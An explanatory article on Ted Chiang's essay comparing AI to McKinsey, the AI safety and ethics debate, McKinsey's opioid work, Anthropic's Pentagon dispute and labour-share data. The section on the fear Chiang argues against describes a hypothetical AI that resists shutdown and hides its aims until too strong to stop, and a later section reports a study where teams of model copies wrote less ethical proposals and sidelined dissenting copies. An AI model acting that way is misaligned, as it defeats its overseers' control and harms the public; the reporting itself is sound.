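# Ted Chiang's essay "Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?"

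## The essay, its author and the AI debate of spring 2023

"Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?" is an essay on the dangers of artificial intelligence by the American science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, published in The New Yorker on 4 May 2023. Chiang argues that AI threatens people chiefly by strengthening the owners of capital against workers. Companies, he says, will use it to replace workers, concentrate wealth and avoid blame for the results. NAB Amplify, a website of the US broadcasters' association, summarized his view as being that AI is dangerous "inasmuch as it increases the power of capitalism." The title comes from his comparison of AI to the management consultancy McKinsey & Company. Chiang is unconvinced by the better-known fear that machines will develop their own goals and stop people from turning them off.

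Chiang uses "capitalism" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, to mean an arrangement in which people with money hold power over, and profit from, people who work. He objects to "the ever-growing concentration of wealth among an ever-smaller number of people", not to buying and selling as such, and he leaves open whether capitalism has to work that way or only does so now.

### Chiang before the essay

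Chiang studied computer science at Brown University and later worked as a technical writer in the software industry, but he is known for a small body of fiction. Almost all the fiction he published in 34 years fits into two story collections. In Michigan Public's *Writer Ted Chiang on AI and grappling with big ideas* (2024), he said this was because he is very slow, not because of any strategy. One of the stories, "Story of Your Life", became the film *Arrival* (2016), and his work has won four Hugo and four Nebula awards, the main prizes in science fiction.

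Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) follows people who raise digital creatures with preferences of their own and come to realise that they can't suspend the creatures whenever they are busy. He had therefore spent years imagining machine minds sympathetically before he wrote the essay. In an interview with Crockett (2025), *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem*, Chiang said that he knows of no physical law against digital beings with subjective experience, but he denies that current systems are heading there. He compares a language model that writes about pain to a printer producing bumper stickers with the words "Baby don't hurt me", and argues that a faster printer is no closer to feeling anything. According to Toohey (2026), in *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word*, he made a similar case in The Atlantic in June 2026, arguing that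 the helpful chatbot a user talks to is a fictional character, just like a Julius Caesar for whom the same model writes lines.

By 2023 Chiang had also written criticism of the AI industry, including a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed and "ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web", which appeared three months before the McKinsey essay. TIME (2023) counted him among the "sharpest critics of AI and the corporations behind it" in a profile for its list of the hundred most influential people in AI.

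### The remark to Ezra Klein

Chiang had expressed the essay's central idea by 30 March 2021, two years before the essay appeared, when the journalist Ezra Klein interviewed him on a podcast. New Savanna's *Ted Chiang's interesting thoughts about AI* (2021) reproduces the exchange. Klein said that many technologists and moral philosophers expect a superintelligent, self-replicating AI and worry that it will kill everyone, and he asked what that worry reflects. Chiang answered that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism", and said the same of most fears of technology.

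He then proposed a thought experiment in which the entire world ran on the principles of Denmark or another Scandinavian country, with universal health care, child care for everyone, and maybe free college and some version of universal basic income (a regular, unconditional state payment to everyone). Chiang thought people in such a world would fear new technology much less. In a longer extract, which the blog kottke.org published as *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism*, he argued that putting people out of work is not intrinsic to any technology; companies lay people off to reduce their costs. He did not expect a strong safety net to make all technology benign, but he thought it would let people weigh a technology's merits and drawbacks without also having to ask how large corporations would use it against them.

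In his thought experiment, Chiang keeps the technology the same, changes the institutions around it, and considers how much fear remains. This works rather well for unemployment, since losing a job is much less harmful in a country that guarantees health care and an income. But Klein had asked about a machine that kills everyone, which would be just as deadly in a country with those guarantees. Chiang's reply makes sense as an answer to that question only if one already thinks such a machine is a remote prospect.

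Chiang told Klein that software at that time was "simpler than an amoeba", and he expected it to advance slowly past the level of an ant, a mouse, a dog and a chimpanzee. He thought humans would be the stronger party for a long time, and he worried more about the suffering they would inflict on machines than about the reverse. The New Yorker had just published his essay "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". Olsen writes in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* that the essay disputes the idea that AI programs could endlessly design better versions of themselves. The interview and that essay came twenty months before the release of ChatGPT. When the McKinsey essay appeared in 2023, kottke.org introduced it, in *Imagining an Alternative to AI-Supercharged Capitalism*, as an expansion of a remark Chiang had made to Klein.

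### The fear the essay argues against

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The one people most often associate with AI comes from superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend.

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024), who places himself mostly among those who worry about this risk, gives a compact version of the argument that links these terms. He starts from two premises. The first is that people can, in the not-too-distant future, build a machine vastly superior to humans in the abilities that matter for taking over the world. The second is that unless its builders take care that its goals match human values, the machine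 may acquire very different goals and put those ahead of human welfare. If both are true, building ever more capable machines without solving alignment could lead to conflict with them, and possibly to the end of humanity.

The second premise is the one newcomers find odd, because they wonder why something so intelligent would want something stupid or terrible. Häggström relies on two ideas. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so being clever helps a machine reach its goal but doesn't determine what that goal is. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that a sufficiently intelligent machine will adopt certain intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, almost regardless of its final goal, because they help with nearly everything.

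The paperclip thought experiment, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses in *Superintelligence* (2014), combines the two. In it, a superintelligent machine's only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It acquires metal and energy because they let it make more paperclips, and it resists being switched off because that would mean fewer. If people would interfere once they understood what it was doing, it has a reason to seem harmless until it is too strong to stop. Eventually it turns the whole planet into paperclips, without hating anyone or malfunctioning.

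Older stories are often used to teach the same lesson, such as those in which a genie ruins someone by granting a wish literally. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has used King Midas, who demanded that everything he touched turn to gold, to show the danger of an AI that does what it is told "instead of what you want it to do", as Chiang puts it in *Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?*. Chiang objects that this is the wrong moral. He writes that the Midas story is about greed, and that readers who conclude they should phrase wishes very carefully have missed the point.

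Chiang's reading of the Midas story seems right as literary criticism, but it is weaker as an objection to Russell. A story can illustrate a problem that its first tellers had no interest in, and the gap between an instruction and the intention behind it exists whatever Midas stands for. Still, the reading lets Chiang raise a different question. Russell asks whether the machine will understand the wish, while Chiang asks who is making the wish and whether granting it exactly as meant would be any better.

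### Two camps

The two questions roughly correspond to two fields, each with its own community. AI safety is concerned with preventing catastrophe from advanced AI, including loss of human control. AI ethics is concerned with harms of AI systems in use, such as discrimination, labour exploitation and unaccountable power. Häggström's list also includes deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property and AI's energy use. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just begun a year of safety work at OpenAI, said in a November 2022 talk that he had until recently thought the two names were near-synonyms. He had since learned that the communities "despise each other", and compared them to the rival Judean liberation fronts in a Monty Python film.

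Häggström thinks the joke exaggerates and that the fields differ mostly in emphasis. He would drop the common labels "near-term" and "long-term" for their concerns, because by 2024 many leading experts thought the decisive breakthrough might come within the decade.

In 2023, though, the two fields disagreed about more than timing. Many in AI safety held that future systems might escape human control and that preparing for this was urgent. Many in AI ethics held that AI was already causing harm, that identifiable companies were responsible, and that talk of doomsday drew attention away from both facts (the distraction argument). Chiang worked in neither field, but his essay is much closer to AI ethics because it focuses on labour and on who takes the blame.

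### March to May 2023

The debate became front-page news that spring. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit devoted to reducing existential risk, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The public debate began slightly after the printed date. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) dates the signature of Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists alive, to 29 March.

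The letter is best known for its warning about nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It also includes the question "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" and says that such decisions must not fall to "unelected tech leaders", a position Chiang could have endorsed.

The research cited in the letter included "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of ever-larger language models. Margaret Mitchell, one of its authors, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's priorities served the institute's supporters, and that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". On 31 March Mitchell, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Angelina McMillan-Major issued a formal reply. According to the summary in DAIR Institute's *Statement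 from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, the harms of AI are "real and present and follow from the acts of people and corporations". The four wanted regulation to aim at transparency, accountability and the prevention of exploitative labour practices.

People signed the pause letter for different reasons, so the signatories can't all be counted as part of the safety camp. For an MIT course that spring, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. *Why They're Worried* reports that almost none had signed with much hope of an actual pause, and most did not envision an apocalypse. One, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line". The signatories' worries included misinformation, lost jobs and power concentration (the gathering of economic or political control in a few firms, states or people).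 The sample is small and self-selected, as Struckman and Kupiec stress, but it suggests that some people signed a letter about runaway machines for reasons close to Chiang's.

At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google and spoke publicly about the technology's dangers. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike that week, and their demands included limits on the studios' use of AI. Chiang's essay came out two days into the strike.

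The most famous document of the season appeared nearly four weeks after the essay, so Chiang cannot have been answering it. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a one-sentence statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and names pandemics and nuclear war as risks of similar scale. Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, counted more than 350 signatories. They included Hinton, Bengio and Russell, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Those in AI safety could take it as confirmation from the people best placed to know that the heads of the companies building the most advanced AI were warning it might end humanity. To anyone who shared Chiang's suspicions, it looked odd that the statement focused on the dangers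 of the technology without mentioning the companies.

### What the essay has to establish

Chiang's thesis depends on three claims, and a reader can accept some of them without the others.

1. **An obedient AI can still do great harm.** In a passage that Schneier (2023), in *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI*, quotes with approval, Chiang imagines software that repeatedly checks whether it has understood its instructions, and argues that it could still do as much damage as McKinsey has. Nobody in AI safety has to deny this. If it is true, alignment with the user's intentions does not make AI safe for everybody else.

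2. **AI as deployed favours capital over labour.** This is largely an empirical matter, about who gains and who loses when companies adopt the technology. It also raises the question of whether different owners, laws or uses could change the result.

3. **Rogue AI is not the main danger.** For Chiang the real doomsday scenario is "AI-supercharged corporations destroying the environment and the working class". This claim does not follow from the other two, because the harm that obedient machines do in the service of shareholders has no bearing on how likely disobedient ones are. It needs an argument of its own, either that machines with dangerous goals are improbable or that they are too distant to deserve the attention they get.

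## Why an obedient AI could still do harm: the comparison with McKinsey

Companies and governments pay McKinsey for advice on how to reach goals they already have. Chiang thinks companies will want the same help from AI, and the same excuse for unpopular decisions. In a passage that *Imagining an Alternative to AI-Supercharged Capitalism* reproduces, he writes that social-media firms use machine learning to keep people glued to their feeds, much as the drugmaker Purdue Pharma used McKinsey to sell more of its painkiller OxyContin. Executives who plan something unpopular can also hire consultants and then say that they followed independent expert advice. With AI, they can say that they are only following "the algorithm", even though they commissioned it.

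Chiang has in mind clients who get exactly what they meant to ask for, from a consulting firm or an AI that works as intended. In the usual reading of the Midas and genie stories, by contrast, a wish goes wrong because of how somebody worded it.

### McKinsey's record

OxyContin is an addictive opioid. In 2007 a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to falsely marketing it as less addictive than other pain medications. McKinsey kept advising Purdue after the plea. According to the US Justice Department, it took on 75 engagements for the company in the United States between 2004 and 2019. In 2010 Purdue released a version of the pill that was harder to abuse, and sales immediately began to fall. In its own analysis, Purdue attributed the decline largely to fewer prescriptions for people who abused the drug and to tighter safeguards against unnecessary prescribing.

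In May 2013 Purdue hired McKinsey to find ways to raise OxyContin revenue quickly. The consultants advised it to "turbocharge" sales by, among other things, marketing harder to the most valuable prescribers, some of whom were writing unsafe and medically unnecessary prescriptions. The consultants knew that OxyContin was being abused. After accompanying a Purdue sales representative, one of them noted that a pharmacist had a gun and was shaking. McKinsey told Purdue that the money at stake was "hundreds of millions, not tens of millions". The campaign slowed the fall in sales.

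This example strongly supports Chiang's argument. Sales had fallen partly because a safety measure was working, and the consultants fully understood what their client wanted done about it.

In December 2024, nineteen months after the essay, McKinsey agreed to pay $650 million, about half to resolve the criminal case and the rest to settle civil claims, mainly that its advice had led to fraudulent billing of public health programmes. Prosecutors also charged its US subsidiary with one felony and one misdemeanour, but under a five-year deferred prosecution agreement they will not pursue the case as long as the company meets their conditions. The Justice Department called this the first time a management consultancy had been held criminally responsible for advice that resulted in a client's crime. McKinsey said in a statement, "We should have appreciated the harm opioids were causing ..." (Claims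 Journal, *Consulting Firm McKinsey to Pay $650M to Resolve Criminal Opioid Probe*, 2024).

The evidence on layoffs is looser. Chiang writes that McKinsey and firms like it "helped normalize the practice of mass layoffs" as a way of raising stock prices and executive pay, and so contributed to the destruction of the American middle class. An anonymous former consultant recounts in Current Affairs' *McKinsey & Company* (2019) that the firm's founder, James McKinsey, left in 1935 to run the department-store chain Marshall Field and cut 1,200 jobs. The business writer Duff McDonald suggests in a book on the firm that McKinsey may have prompted more layoffs than any other entity in corporate history. It is hard to know how many of these layoffs would have happened without McKinsey. The former consultant concedes that some companies would not have survived without layoffs, but argues that in many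 other cases nobody considered the alternatives.

### Who takes the blame

Chiang's phrase "capital's willing executioners" is the subtitle of the Current Affairs article. Its author appears to be Garrison Lovely, since a 2023 Jacobin interview under his name, *McKinsey Is Ultraprestigious. It's Also a Blight on the World*, mentions the article when introducing a former McKinsey employee.

The "execution" in the title is partly a pun. The author was on a McKinsey team serving a federal agency that changed direction when Donald Trump first took office. When the team objected to helping with the change, a senior colleague reassured them that the firm "does execution, not policy". The author also says that McKinsey puts the client's logo on its slides, and rarely its own name, so that a leaked document would not be traced to the firm.

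Chiang focuses mostly on how the client avoids blame, but in this account the consultants avoid it too. The client can say that the experts recommended the plan, and the experts can say that the client chose it. Similarly, a company that uses AI can blame the algorithm, and the developer can say that the company decided how to use it.

In the Purdue case the excuse eventually failed, and McKinsey paid about seven times the $93 million it had earned from the client. But that took eleven years from the 2013 engagement, and prosecutors could act only because the conduct was criminal. When a layoff is lawful, executives risk only their reputations, and saying that the consultants or the software recommended it may still protect them.

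Chiang returned to blame in "No, Artificial Intelligence Is Not Conscious", an Atlantic essay that Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism* (2026) dates to 3 June 2026. He argues that people who mistake a chatbot's fluency for consciousness or moral agency risk "assigning responsibility to entirely the wrong parties". He adds that the companies selling these models "typically encourage this misunderstanding" (quoted in Ingram, *Is Atlantic writer Ted Chiang conscious?*). Companies could shift blame to a chatbot with a mind of its own even more easily than to an algorithm. The philosopher Matthew Adelstein replied in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Consciousness* that Chiang is far too certain. Adelstein's best guess is that current systems are not conscious, but he thinks nobody understands consciousness well enough to be sure, and that a mistaken denial could lead people to mistreat huge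 numbers of digital minds. He barely touches the point about responsibility, which may not depend on consciousness anyway, since McKinsey's consultants are conscious and their firm still had to pay.

### The argument in steps

Chiang does not number his premises, but his argument comes to something like this:

1. An AI that does exactly what its user asks makes the user better at achieving whatever the user wants.
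2. The main paying users of AI are companies pursuing shareholder value.
3. The pursuit of shareholder value often harms people.
4. A developer that limits its AI to harmless work will lose customers to a developer that doesn't.

The first three claims imply that obedience does not make AI safe for the public. The fourth is meant to rule out the obvious remedy of building an AI that refuses harmful work. In the passage Schneier quotes, Chiang compares this remedy to fighting McKinsey by founding a consultancy that offers only "pro-social" solutions. He says the largest companies would keep hiring McKinsey because its solutions do more for shareholder value.

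A perfectly obedient AI would amplify its user's aims, almost by definition, but developers train the models they sell to refuse some requests. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested how well that training works in a scenario very like Chiang's. The team, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, built simulated consultancies in which copies of one model took roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern, and emailed one another. Each consultancy wrote proposals for ten profit-seeking clients. The researchers based the ten cases on conduct that US federal agencies had penalised, including one case about painkiller sales. For comparison, a single copy of the model wrote proposals for the same clients.

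A second AI model graded the proposals for business value and for ethics, which the researchers defined as adherence to the principles Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. With Claude Opus 4.1, the consultancies scored higher than the single copy on business value but lower on ethics. On the painkiller task, the single copy averaged 5.16 out of 7 for ethics and the consultancies 3.42, even with outright refusals excluded. Human raters, who did not know the source of each proposal, also found the consultancies' work less ethical.

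The reasons resemble those in the Current Affairs article. Copies with a narrow job, such as financial projections, did it without considering ethics. When some copies raised concerns, the others didn't answer and then left them off later emails. At McKinsey, the former consultant writes, associates can decline to work for a tobacco company, but the firm takes the work as long as a partner can find enough people who don't mind. McKinsey's consultants gave 27 times as much to Hillary Clinton's campaign as to Trump's, but the firm still worked for agencies under Trump.

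The result depends on the model. The ethics gap in the consulting tasks shrank from 0.48 to 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the newer Claude Opus 4.5, but it did not shrink at all in a separate task, building a news recommender. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team. So developers can apparently train a model to resist a client's worst aims, at least in a simulation, but they can't assume that a well-behaved model will stay that way as part of an organisation.

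The main paying users of AI are probably companies. Anthropic had revenue running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), and 11,900 customers paying more than $100,000 a year, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026). Customers of that size must nearly all be organisations. This doesn't quite prove that most of the revenue comes from companies, because 11,900 customers paying the minimum would bring in only about $1.2 billion a year. Some large customers are also governments, whose aims can be harmful without having anything to do with shareholders.

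Chiang's argument assumes only that the pursuit of shareholder value often harms people. A commenter on Schneier's blog objected that Chiang treats workers and shareholders as if they were always different people, which makes "capital" a straw man, and that most people's work has become safer over the past century. That is a fair complaint about the essay's tone, but companies can do a great deal of good and still harm people often.

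The more serious objection is that law and competition restrain companies. Competition works best when the person who might be harmed also chooses what to buy. In the Purdue case, doctors chose the drug, patients took it, and public programmes often paid, so little stopped a harmful sales campaign from being profitable. The law worked better, though slowly. As part of the settlement, McKinsey may not do marketing or sales work on controlled substances for five years, and it must screen its engagements for risk. In this line of business, prosecutors have in effect required McKinsey to become a little more like the pro-social firm that Chiang thinks cannot compete. If the law bound every supplier in the same way, clients could not turn to a less scrupulous firm. Chiang's claim about lost customers therefore holds only where the law leaves suppliers free to differ.

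### Do developers with limits lose customers?

This part of the argument is the easiest to test because several AI developers now publish limits on what their models will do. The most elaborate example is the 79-page "constitution" that Anthropic released for Claude in January 2026. In it, Anthropic instructs Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

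In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the legal scholar Abiri (2026) admires Anthropic's constitution but doubts that such commitments survive commercial pressure. Voluntary principles "persist until they become inconvenient", he writes. His example is OpenAI, which announced personalised advertising in January 2026 after two years of presenting ads as incompatible with trustworthy AI. The example is slightly weaker than he suggests, because in one of the statements he cites, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called ads "a last resort", which did not rule them out. Abiri also objects that the constitution does not cover the models Anthropic supplies to the US military, where he thinks ethical limits matter most.

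Anthropic's military contracts did contain limits, which led to the clearest case so far of a customer rejecting a supplier's restrictions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its account from the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" within three days. Anthropic refused. A week later Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and his department ordered its removal within 180 days.

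Anthropic sued, but two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the exclusion on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, which suggests that Anthropic's limits reached further into government work than Abiri implies. They also held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court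 would probably take it up.

So far this is close to what Chiang predicted, with a government in place of a Fortune 100 company. But the Pentagon had trouble giving up Claude. Abiri cites reports that after the government banned Claude, US forces kept using it in the war against Iran, including to identify targets, because it was too deeply embedded in classified systems to remove. A restricted product can apparently keep a customer for a while if it is useful enough.

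Few of Anthropic's other customers seem to have left. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* that the company was profitable on an adjusted basis in the third quarter of 2026, and TMTPost's figures show its annualised revenue growing by $10 billion in October. If most companies preferred an unrestricted AI, as Chiang expected, a developer known for its restrictions would probably not be doing so well.

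One possible answer is that the restrictions rarely get in a company's way. Few businesses want to build biological weapons or run autonomous warfare, and prohibiting these uses doesn't stop a company from using Claude to replace its staff. Claude's training does affect some commercial advice, as the simulated consultancies showed, but those cases were drawn from conduct that regulators had already penalised. A limit that roughly follows the law barely restricts a law-abiding customer. The Pentagon, by contrast, asked for uses it considered lawful, and Anthropic lost it as a customer. This is only one case, but it fits a narrower version of Chiang's claim, in which customers tolerate a developer's limits until those limits rule out something lawful they badly want to do.

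The pressure on those limits may also grow. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion in commitments by the end of 2030, nearly all for computing capacity. That averages more than $100 billion a year, more than the company's annual revenue when it reported the figure. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it would soon have more shareholders to satisfy.

### Obedience may still be necessary

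Even if all of Chiang's premises are true, they show only that obedience is not enough to prevent harm, and AI safety researchers can accept that while still thinking obedience is necessary. An AI that ignored Purdue's instructions and pursued its own goals would not necessarily have sold less OxyContin, and it might have done something worse. Chiang's own concerns also give him a reason to want controllable AI. A law against using AI to market opioids to reckless prescribers would achieve little if developers could not build models that reliably refuse to do so when a paying customer insists.

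So it matters whom the AI obeys. An aligned system may serve its designer or its user, and in the Pentagon dispute the two wanted different things. Anthropic's constitution ranks the company's instructions first, then those of businesses that build on Claude, then those of individual users. The judges accepted that Anthropic's control over the model could be a security risk to its customer. Abiri objects that no public body gave the company that authority.

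He points to a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for an AI model. Their list overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half. A model trained on the public's list showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's, and performed equally well on language and reasoning tasks. A developer can apparently train an AI on principles the public helped to write, but companies may not choose to buy it, since without a law they could still go to a developer that hadn't consulted the public.

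## Does AI favour capital over labour, and could it do otherwise?

Chiang criticises capitalism as a system in which people with money profit from those who work and hold power over them. He excludes markets from this criticism, describing them as "a property of many economic systems" in the passage that Damiani (2023) quotes in *Critical Readings in AI*. By this definition, a bakery is capitalist if an outside investor owns it and lives on the profits, but not if its staff own it in equal shares, even though it still buys flour, sells bread and competes with other bakeries.

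Chiang thinks AI strengthens investors. *Imagining an Alternative to AI-Supercharged Capitalism* quotes him as writing that AI "promises to offer managers a cheap replacement for human workers". Managers buy the software, and they want lower costs. He leaves open whether AI could do something else. But according to NAB Amplify, he says that if nobody can find ways for AI to reduce the concentration of wealth, it is hard to call the technology neutral, let alone beneficial.

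### The Luddites

People who object to labour-saving technology are often called Luddites, after the English workers who smashed industrial machines in the 1810s. Chiang accepts the label and thinks "we should all strive to be Luddites". His reasons, as summarised in bnnyng's online notes, are that wages were falling, food prices were rising and factories were unsafe, while the owners' profits grew. On this view, the Luddites wanted economic justice and did not oppose machines as such. When someone uses "Luddite" as an insult, Chiang suggests asking whether they want to improve people's lives or only to increase the private accumulation of capital.

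The journalist Brian Merchant tells much the same story in *Blood in the Machine*, which the Carnegie Endowment describes as a sympathetic history. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) draws on Merchant and stresses that the machine-breakers were skilled craftsmen who knew the technology well and objected to who controlled it. Many had first petitioned Parliament for minimum wages. In 1812 Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death.

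A commenter on Schneier's blog calls the Luddites vandals who built nothing. A better objection is that the machines made clothes cheaper, and many buyers were poor. If the weavers had won, other workers would have paid more for clothes. Chiang may be right about the Luddites' motives, but that doesn't settle whether their victory would have been just to everyone.

The economist David Ricardo at first believed that the new spinning machines would benefit everybody, including workers, but he later came to think that machinery could hurt them. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, economists whose work Knowable Magazine describes, hold up Ricardo's willingness to change his mind as a model for policymakers today. They think that with careful policy, AI might help restore decently paid middle-class jobs.

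### Five doctors and one tool

In August 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had praised Chiang's essay in 2023, and the data scientist Nathan Sanders published *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*. Schneier and Sanders (2026) quote Chiang's remark that most fears about AI are fears about capitalism, and try to separate technological problems, such as an AI mixing up facts, from problems of incentives, such as who benefits from an AI that works.

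Schneier and Sanders imagine an AI assistant for doctors. It could give each doctor more time with patients, or the practice's managers could use it to give one doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four. They give no further figures, so suppose, for illustration, that five doctors each see 20 patients a day for 20 minutes each. Each visit takes four minutes of conversation and 16 minutes of records and other routine work, all of which the assistant takes over.

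If the practice keeps all five doctors, each patient gets 20 minutes of conversation instead of four. If it keeps one, that doctor can see all 100 patients in the same working day, at four minutes each. The patients notice little difference, and the practice saves four salaries, which at $250,000 each comes to $1 million a year, minus the price of the tool. Schneier and Sanders don't discuss a third option. If enough people are waiting for an appointment, the five doctors could see 500 patients a day, and nobody would have to lose a job.

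The software is identical in all three cases, so the example supports the view that AI doesn't have to favour capital. But the technology also matters. If the tool saved only two of the 16 minutes, managers could not use it to replace five doctors with one.

Schneier and Sanders say market incentives decide the outcome, which is a little different from Chiang's position. Suppose the five doctors own the practice together, so that it is not capitalist in his sense. They would probably rather not fire one another. But if the practice across town fires most of its doctors and cuts its prices, they may have to do the same or lose their patients. The pressure comes from competition, which Chiang says he isn't criticizing.

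In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue that competition can push firms to automate more than is good even for the firms themselves. *When the Algorithm Comes for You* describes a version of this argument in which twenty firms share a market. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all the savings, but it bears only a twentieth of the sales lost because the worker has less to spend, and its rivals bear the rest.

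Suppose that replacing one worker saves a firm $30,000 a year and costs the twenty firms $40,000 between them. The firm's own share of that loss is $2,000, so it gains $28,000. Its rivals lose $38,000, leaving the twenty firms $10,000 worse off overall. When all twenty do the same, they all lose. The argument is theoretical, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas leave empirical tests to future work. It also depends on workers not quickly finding other jobs at similar pay. If the argument is right, some automation harms workers without benefiting owners, so "capital against labour" doesn't quite describe it.

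### Workers' share of income

The labour share, the part of output or income that goes to workers as pay and benefits, is the most direct measure of what Chiang is worried about. The latest US figure, 52.8% for the second quarter of 2026, is the lowest in a series that goes back to 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, notes that corporate profits rose 9% in that quarter, and that the labour share was 63.9% at the start of 2000.

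Workers' measured share of income depends on what statisticians divide by. The Commerce Department divides pay and benefits by gross domestic income, which gave 49.6% for the third quarter of 2026. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), that puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

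Most of this decline can't be due to generative AI, because it began more than two decades before ChatGPT came out. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports a November 2026 statement by the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr that the share had stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. The Bureau's figure fell by 0.9 points between the first and second quarters of 2026, about as much as it had been losing every two years since 2000. That drop looks steep, but one quarter is not much evidence because these series fluctuate.

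Pay can also rise while the labour share falls, because the average wage equals output per worker multiplied by the labour share. If output per worker is $100,000 and the share is 60%, the average worker gets $60,000 and owners get $40,000. Suppose automation then raises output per worker to $125,000 and cuts the share to 52%. The average worker now gets $65,000, up 8%, and owners get $60,000, up 50%.

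Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that automation usually raises wages while reducing labour's share of income. They prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, where doubling all inputs doubles output, wages are highest at a particular labour share, which depends only on the amount of capital per worker. When labour's share is above that level, more automation lowers the share and raises wages. They estimate that the United States and eleven other industrialized countries are all above it, and that the falling labour share accounted for 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

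This is a serious problem for Chiang's claim that corporations with AI will destroy the working class, but much less of one for his complaint about the concentration of wealth, because in the example above the workers are richer and the gap is wider. Autor and Kausik expect the shift to cause social and political trouble. Their historical data also end before generative AI, and an average wage can rise while some groups of workers do badly.

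### Jobs and pay since ChatGPT

The clearest sign of such a group comes from American payroll records held by the company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in the August revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used them to follow millions of workers through June 2026. They found no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

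Companies produced this gap mostly by hiring fewer young people, and hardly at all by dismissing them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to replace human work, while employment was flat or rising where they use it mainly to assist that work. This fits the medical example, since the effect on jobs depends on how people use the tool.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap persists when they exclude technology firms and when they account for interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they control for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys than in their sample.

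In a much larger international study, *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) analysed 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. They inferred that a company had adopted AI if it advertised jobs that involved using it, then compared the foreign affiliates of adopters with similar affiliates of other companies. The junior share of the workforce fell at the adopters' affiliates, mainly because senior employment grew. If an office with 40 juniors and 60 seniors hires ten more seniors, for example, its junior share falls from 40% to 36% without anybody losing a job. The study also found tentative signs of modest growth in total employment.

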